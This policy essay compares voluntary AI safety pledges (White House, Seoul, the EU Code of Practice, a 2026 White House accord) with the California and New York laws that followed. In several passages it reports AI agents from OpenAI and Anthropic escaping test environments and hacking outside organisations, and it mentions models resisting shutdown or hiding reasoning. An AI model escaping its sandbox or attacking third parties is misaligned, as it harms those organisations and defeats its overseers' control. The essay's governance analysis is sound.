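In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second pact, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China.

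AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which is narrower than the White House list but commits companies to more. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no measure could keep its risk below the thresholds.

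Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The American chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had likewise let each member decide what results to aim for. Under the Seoul text, though, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company may change its approach later if it publishes the change and the reasons.

The British government called the 16 original signatories the most significant AI companies in the world. That was debatable even then, because Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek had not signed. It became harder to defend in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model. A firm that seems too small to matter when a pact is signed can become an important holdout within a year. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records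 that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, including Nvidia and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Those two had, however, signed a separate set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether all 16 signatories had acted on their commitments. The commitments were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the team split them into 30 yes-or-no items in the original wording. The promise to protect model weights became three items: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The team searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two members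 independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 items (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). These six companies made up the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, and no other company scored above 53 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

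| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and marks of origin | 92% | Companies without image or audio models passed automatically |
| Public reports on models | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research on social harms | 55% | Only two companies showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government non-public information |
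| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every risk on the list |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company earned the item on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study gives two averages for the commitment to protect model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Palantir gets no credit in the lower average and full marks in the higher one. The commitment ranks last with either average.

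It is also the least reliable score. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so and scored zero on them. Companies have the most reason to stay silent about how they protect their weights, since a detailed account would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that each item was documented by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

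Some scores are too generous. Meta received credit for the item on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Companies that made no images or sound received full marks for watermarking, while the eight that did averaged 84 per cent.

A larger limitation is that Wang and colleagues had no scores for non-signatories such as xAI, or for any company before July 2023. They therefore could not tell whether the pledge changed anyone's conduct. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical firms outside it. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45, and the team suspects that the first group's business practices fitted the pledge's text better.

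### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Four developers agreed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the government test models before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, was easy to check. Ten months after the deadline, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covered the frameworks of 12 developers, fewer than had signed, and scored how well each would identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 per cent, compared with a median of about 18 per cent. The paper found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

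The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, credited Meta and xAI with real progress in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta's framework was the only one with thresholds based on outcomes, though the institute judged its trigger for action too high. xAI had set numerical thresholds but had not explained what it would do if a model crossed one. The institute's comparison table from the same exercise, *Risk Identification* (2025), shows no public framework for Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, by then called Z.ai. Of these three, only Zhipu had made a pledge at Seoul, so only its case is non-compliance.

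Some companies that published a framework later loosened it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. It would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

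Both companies announced the changes and gave reasons, as called for in the Seoul text, so neither clearly broke the pact. But the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above its threshold has no exception for what competitors do, and these revisions come close to adding one. Brau and Carraro modelled this problem, in which signatories lose customers to outsiders. A minimum membership requirement might have reassured companies, but the Seoul pact had none.

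### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including harm from weapons, hacking and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

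These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts wrote it with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers, while a third, on safety and security, is relevant only to makers of the most advanced models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show another way that they meet them.

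A law already requires the outcome, so the EU Code is not quite a voluntary pact. It works more like the American nuclear industry's training scheme, in which operators can satisfy a federal rule with programmes that their own institute accredits. Holdouts also gain less by staying out. A chemical company outside its industry's security code could skip the work altogether, but a developer outside the EU Code must still meet the legal requirement in some other way.

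Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and he warned that Europe's approach would hold back frontier models there and the European companies that build on them. The complaint about scope has some merit. Although the Code is voluntary, regulators who have approved one way of complying are likely to measure others against it, and a company that did less would have to persuade them that it still met the Act's requirements. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, since a company that stays out has less certainty than one that signs.

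Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which no regulator could enforce, but declined to sign the one text that a regulator would use to judge its conduct.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached, so it must show compliance on copyright and transparency by other means.

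In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. Eight had also signed at Seoul: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 include the German developers Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs and the American software company ServiceNow. Most of the 21 don't build models at the frontier. The list has no Chinese company, although Zhipu signed at Seoul. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, and the Act exempts freely licensed models from some of the documentation duties unless they are among the most advanced. A fine may also seem unlikely to Chinese companies with little business in Europe.

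The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that most providers of the most advanced models have signed. That is probably true by number of companies, but Meta and the Chinese developers are a large exception.

### The Commission's powers and its first test

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can examine a model's source code and use outside experts if necessary. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

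Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Officials setting a fine must take account of what the company promised in a code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces that part of the Act.

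The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talk with a company about how it assesses and limits risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) predicts that the office will use its formal powers only if those talks fall short.

The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed attacks by Claude on three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month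 or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The case may depend on whether the Act applies at all, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers questioned that reading in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the lawyers are right, the EU's binding law does not cover the stage at which these models did their damage. Both companies face scrutiny despite having signed the Code, while Meta, which refused to sign, does not appear in the reported plan. The Commission seems to have chosen whom to question based on the incidents.

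### What California and New York took from the pledges

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's, which they did. The rewritten act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

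| Subject | What companies had promised | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one with risk thresholds (Seoul) | Must publish one and follow it | Largely the same |
| Changes to the framework | Publish them with reasons (Seoul) | Must publish them with reasons within 30 days | Largely the same |
| Report on each new model | Yes (White House) | Required at release | Required at release |
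| Protection of unreleased weights | Yes (both) | Framework must describe it | Framework must describe it |
| Outside testing | Yes (White House) | Must disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not use any | Largely the same |
| Not deploying a model above its risk threshold | Yes (Seoul) | No such duty | In the version legislators first passed, but not in the final law |
| Serious incidents | Work towards sharing information (White House) | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
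| Employees who raise concerns | Nothing | Protection from retaliation | No new protection |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The legal requirements in the top half of the table nearly copy the voluntary pledges. Even the Seoul rule on changing a framework carries over, now with a 30-day limit. When OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their policies, they published the new text and explained it, which is roughly what SB 53 would have required.

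SB 53's largest additions cover matters the pledges left out. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, which the Seoul text addressed only in general terms. New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report each year.

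Both laws omit the Seoul pact's promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, so they are weaker than the pact on this point. SB 53 can enforce that promise only if a company has written it into its own framework, and the company can remove it as long as it explains the change within 30 days.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. If agents hacked four organisations without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it unless the agents had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greatly increased risk of catastrophe.

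Neither state law covers watermarks, rewards for reporting flaws or research on social harms, all of which the White House commitments included. Since August 2026, the EU has required AI-generated content to carry marks that software can read. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on labelling such content, far more than have signed the code for general-purpose models.

### How developers lobbied

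OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest signatories, opposed the first attempt to turn the pledges into law. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required the largest developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue over serious harm. Wiener argued that it mainly required companies to do what they had already promised. Anthropic asked for changes, won several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

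Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, who had praised the commitments when the British government announced them in Seoul. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along those lines. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other developers already followed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU Code, or had agreements with federal safety testers, as complying with California's rules. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill, and Meta set up a political fund for California elections. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

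New York's legislature went further at first. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill's text with that of California's law. After she signed the compromise, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they supported it and asked for a federal law.

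Chemical companies had also resisted one kind of regulation and then backed another, but they wanted a law to bind the many plants outside their pact. The American AI companies most likely to meet both of California's thresholds (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had all signed at Seoul, so SB 53 bound few American firms that had not already signed. Its supporters among the signatories had more to gain from one mild rule in place of several harsher ones than from binding outsiders, like the car makers who complained of fifty state repair bills.

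### Codification, and only of part of the pledges

Judging by their dates, these laws were not a response to broken or loosened promises. The European Parliament voted for duties on makers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the first White House pledge. Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months before companies made pledges at the Seoul summit. SB 53 was well on its way through the legislature when Wang and colleagues published their scores in August 2025.

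Several supporters of the pledges had also expected laws to follow. The White House had called its commitments a first step towards binding obligations. When the British government announced the Seoul text, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said regulation would have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought it helped lay the foundation for domestic laws.

SB 53 largely makes the old voluntary pledges binding, as one might expect legislators to do when signatories default. But SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill would have required considerably more, so the final state laws alone could mislead readers about what legislators sought. Those laws copy the pledges because that is what survived a veto in California and the threat of one in New York. Similarly, a congressional committee set aside a broader car-repair bill and adopted the industry's own memorandum.

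SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore codify the pledges' disclosure commitments and add penalties, incident reports and, in California, whistleblower protection. EU legislators wrote their duties for their own reasons, not to replace the pledges, but those duties now cover much of the same matter with stronger sanctions. The companies' later conduct is better evidence that a pact's failure predicts regulation, because their loosened frameworks give legislators a reason to return to the promise the laws left out.

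The likely effect of the disclosure rules is disputed. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and argues that forced disclosure works well for a simple tool, such as a sentencing formula used by courts, where trade secrecy is the only obstacle. It works less well for models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour, because a company may honestly publish results that mislead everyone, including the company. Rost did all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, the states have written into law the part of the pledges that will lose its value soonest as models improve.

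California's thresholds could also become outdated. A limit of 10²⁶ operations identifies powerful models only as long as building them takes that much computing, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. Under the law, a state agency is supposed to recommend updates each year, but legislators would have to adopt them.

The laws have not ended the White House commitments, which by their own terms last until regulations cover substantially the same issues, and no federal law does. A signatory whose models fall below California's threshold, as Apple's probably did when it joined in 2024, has no duties under either state law. Within the United States, the 2023 commitments are still the main public statement of its obligations.

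## The White House accord of September 2026 and the companies outside it

In 2026 the federal government added two voluntary arrangements to the commitments that American AI companies had made in 2023. A June executive order allows developers to show officials their models before release. In the September accord, six companies promised to set up checks on themselves.

### The June executive order

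On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that he had postponed the month before. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders gain if they can use it first. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers of advanced models to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified tests of what models can do.

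The order bars mandatory licensing, so a developer that shows nobody its model before release day breaks no rule. Congress could still make access compulsory, and a later president could lift the ban by executive order. For now, officials have no stronger measure to use if a company refuses.

Officials also did not release the details of the review framework. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked the administration to release the framework. The coalition argued that Congress needed to see it while working on binding rules, and that the public should be able to oversee the officials who review the models. Without the text, outsiders could hardly judge how much a participating developer was doing.

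### How Meta's chief executive came to draft the accord

The accord took about a week to go from an idea to a signed text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to Stan, Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests. The lunch had 31 guests, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

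Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice fourteen months earlier, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft of the White House accord. The accord looks a little like the outcome of Manzini's bargaining model, in which the most reluctant firm sets the terms. But Anthropic, which had been asking for much more, signed the same text. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu read this as treating the job as done.

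### Four layers, on the pattern of company accounts

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reprints most of the text, which has the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four layers closely resemble the way American listed companies check their accounts.

| Layer | What the signatories promised | Nearest equivalent in company accounts |
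|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Controls over financial reporting, which managers must assess every year |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Internal audit department |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Audit firm, whose opinion investors can read |
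| Committee of independent directors | Receive reports from the people in the other three layers and see that problems get fixed | Audit committee of the board |

Congress required much of what the right-hand column lists in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It also created a public board that inspects audit firms and writes the standards they follow. The accord has the same layers, but no law requires them. Companies face no penalty for a breach and don't have to publish their results, and no official has the job of enforcing the promises or reviewing the results.

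Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of the work its AI agents do. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. But the accord sets no deadline, and the company can keep using the agents in the meantime without having to tell the government, its customers or the other signatories. This may be enough if the committee does its job well, but otherwise outsiders will probably learn of the problem only from a leak or an accident.

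The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments had expected a law, but the 2026 signatories only allowed for one, and none promised to support it.

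### The companies that signed and those that did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Trump signed as president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign. AMD, Nvidia's rival in AI chips, did not sign either, although The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* pictures its chief executive, Lisa Su, among the guests.

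Microsoft's reasons are unclear, but a dislike of outside checks is probably not among them. Two weeks before the lunch, Nadella had publicly backed outside evaluators (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate*, 2026). The company had also published a draft code of conduct that bars its own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Nadella said that advanced AI must stay under human control and that he wanted businesses to have more control over the models they use (Compton, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, 2026). Perhaps Microsoft preferred its own text to one that a competitor had written in a week. Perhaps its lawyers wanted more time, since a listed company that breaks a public promise can face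 claims that it misled customers or investors.

There is even less evidence about why Amazon stayed out. Bezos chairs its board but does not run the company, so he may not have been in a position to commit it on the day of the accord. That would not explain its apparent absence over the next two months. The deadlines the White House published in December covered only the original six companies, so it appears that neither Microsoft nor Amazon had joined by then.

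Microsoft and Amazon both count as holdouts because they own a great deal of the computing power that frontier AI needs and build their own models. But the accord still applies to many of the models they sell. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and each sells its partner's models through its cloud service. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to audit their controls, but Microsoft and Amazon have not, so a customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft relies partly on controls that the accord doesn't cover.

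All six signatories are American. The table sets out where the main outsiders stand.

| Outsider | Other pledges | Laws that reach it | What it could gain by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon | White House 2023, Seoul, EU code | EU AI Act, and probably the California and New York laws | No audit promise that anyone could accuse it of breaking |
| Apple | White House 2023 | EU AI Act for models it offers there | Little, since it is not a leading developer |
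| Mistral AI (France) | Seoul, EU code | EU AI Act | Little, since European law already binds it |
| Zhipu (China) | Seoul | EU AI Act for models it offers there | No American-style audit of its models |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (China) | A Chinese industry alliance's commitments | EU AI Act for models they offer there | The same |

Every company in the table benefits if the accord delays a federal law, because such a law would probably cover anyone who offers a frontier model to Americans. Cost is a poor explanation for staying out, at least for Microsoft and Amazon, which could easily afford an audit. They also have duties in Europe and probably in California that overlap with the accord's first layer, on internal controls. By staying out, they avoid the outside auditor and the board committee, which neither state law requires.

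Chinese companies were always unlikely to sign an American president's accord. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in the same week (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His position had softened a little by November, when he discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen and said, without giving details, that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*.

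### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates, but the White House supplied some on 3 December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. SpaceX has now replaced xAI on the list of companies.

Under the schedule reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then.

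These deadlines are for setting up the system. No date yet applies to the audits themselves, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had tested anything. The order is also a little odd, because companies must hire the auditor a month before they need standards for it to audit against. That may be harmless, or even useful if auditors help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. The wording also leaves each company a lot of room to set its own minimum.

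The accord leaves checking to each company's own auditor and directors. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed the dates with the companies, but the pledges are still voluntary and it cannot penalize a company that is late. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post, which would be closer to a real inspector. Until there is one, the main pressure on the companies is publicity. The White House published each company's dates on X, so on 1 January reporters can ask each of the six whether it has hired an auditor.

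### The incidents and the public mood

Political pressure for the accord came largely from the companies' own accidents. Over the summer Meta disclosed a testing incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic had, and by the end of September Anthropic's count of unauthorised intrusions had reached four, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord's most specific promise is that models will not hack other systems, and it probably would not have been included without those disclosures. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

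Trump also had to consider the midterms on 3 November, which Republicans faced while many communities were angry about data centres. Those communities blamed the centres for raising electricity demand and prices. Trump called the accord "a form of protection".

Opinion polls pointed the same way. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, one of five surveys that Our World in Data compared, found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results show widespread worry, but not how many people would vote against a senator for blocking an AI bill.

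Unusually, some of the companies were also asking for restraint. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve models so that work on the risks can keep up. He also recalled his earlier calls for regulation and warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Bishop reports that OpenAI and Musk called for a slowdown too. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, and rivals that agree among themselves to slow down may run into antitrust law, so a slowdown probably needs government backing. The companies that wanted a slowdown signed an accord that covers audits but does not address pace.

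### What Congress was likely to do

Federal bills had stalled by the day of the signing. In mid-September John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried and failed to speed a bill through the Senate that would make developers of advanced AI install an emergency "kill switch" (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed requiring safety testing before the release of new models (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). His bill would also have made early government access and incident reports compulsory, whereas the June order only encourages access. A Republican objection blocked the bill in the week of the signing, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

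Both senators used a shortcut that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if nobody objects. Because one senator can block a bill under this procedure, the failures are very weak evidence of how many senators would vote for either bill. It also matters that one sponsor came from each party.

Bipartisan talks on a larger bill were the more serious threat. Negotiators wanted a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a power for the government to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. But *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold 2026) had already reported that senators disagreed about how far to go. By 16 September, a law before the midterms had become very unlikely (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress’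 AI safety window is closing*). On the morning of the lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the election.

So the companies did not sign to escape a bill that was about to pass. If they feared a law, it was one that might come later, after another incident or under another Congress. Democrats take control of the House in January, which will make it easier to start hearings and bills there. Any bill would still have to pass the Senate and get past Trump, who has pushed back on calls for new safety rules and said AI companies should police themselves.

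Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more sweeping bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban looks likely to become law under this president, though a bill as sweeping as the first can make a testing requirement seem moderate.

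The administration has put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into passing a federal one. Its policy framework, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. In April xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state, according to a Washington Legal Foundation paper (WLF, 2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days later. State legislators then began replacing it with a narrower one.

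This matters for the accord because the laws that American developers must obey come from states. If Congress wrote the four layers into a statute and overrode the state laws in the same bill, the signatories would get a rule they already claim to follow, and California's and New York's rules on incident reports and published frameworks could disappear. A developer might reasonably prefer that to no federal law. An override with nothing in its place would suit some developers even better, and it would leave the accord as the main check on frontier AI in the United States.

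### The argument over the accord

The best argument for the accord is its speed. Zuckerberg's draft became a signed text in about a week, while the Senate talks were failing, and the first companies should have auditors by the end of the year. The accord also goes further than state law in one important respect, because the six signatories have promised an independent audit.

Under the accord, the companies can also revise their standards as models improve, without waiting for a legislature to amend a computing threshold. But they can loosen the standards just as easily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their own safety policies.

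Supporters of self-regulation also argue that a rule binding only American companies might let Chinese developers catch up, and Trump has made American dominance in AI central to his presidency. This concern is a reasonable objection to a long pause or a slow licensing system, but a much weaker one to an audit, which needn't delay a release. Amodei takes the worry about authoritarian governments seriously and still thinks AI development should slow down.

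The main objection to the accord is that companies control their own oversight. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), by Tom Wheeler, who used to run the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of that oversight. Each company picks and pays its auditor and writes the standards the auditor will apply, and no public body hears complaints about poor audits. If OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings, as The New York Times reported, a new internal team will help only if executives can't dismiss its warnings too, and the accord leaves it to each company and its directors to ensure that.

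Critics also have reason to fear that the accord will make legislation seem less urgent. Sacks's reaction supports that fear, but Amodei's and Zuckerberg's remarks don't, and the accord's text does not rule out legislation.

At the G7 summit in June, AI companies proposed a common system for setting standards in which governments would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society help set the standards and the results are enforceable. The September accord has neither feature. The smallest helpful change would probably be for each company to publish a summary of its auditor's findings, so that outsiders could at least compare the six companies.

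## What the replaced pacts share, and how AI compares

The White House accord has no track record yet, so the table applies the seven questions to eight earlier pacts that have one. The last column gives the first binding law on the same subject and the number of years between the pact and that law.

| Pact | Threat of a law | Who was outside | Target for each firm | Checks and sanctions | Technology out of scope | Outside lever | Signatories who wanted a law | First law |
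|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European car CO2, 1998 | Strong at signing | About 10% of sales | No | Official yearly data, no sanction | No | European Parliament | No | EU regulation, 11 years |
| US repair data, 2014 | Strong, then a five-year truce | Tesla | Yes, loosely worded | Complaints panel, no penalty | Yes | State ballots | Repair groups, and car makers from 2025 | Massachusetts, 7 years |
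| Canadian repair data, 2009 | Strong, then gone | Tesla | Yes, loosely worded | No legal penalty | Yes | Provincial legislatures | Little sign of it | Quebec, 14 years |
| US chemical plants, 2002 | Strong | 93% of sites | Yes | Outside verifiers, expulsion | No | Congress, some states | Yes | Act of Congress, 4 years |
| Automatic braking, 2016 | Weak | Under 1% of sales | Yes | Published yearly figures, no sanction | Yes | Congress | Not the car makers | Act of Congress, 6 years |
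| US nuclear operators, 1979 | Federal rules already in force | Nobody | Yes | Regular inspections, insurance premiums | No | Congress, courts | No need | None after 47 years, except on training |
| DNA synthesis, 2009 | Weak until about 2022 | Most suppliers | Yes | Test on joining | Partly | State legislatures | Yes | California, 17 years |
| AI pledges, 2023 | Signatories expected a law | xAI at first, most Chinese developers | Partly | None | Yes | State legislatures | Some | California, 2 years |

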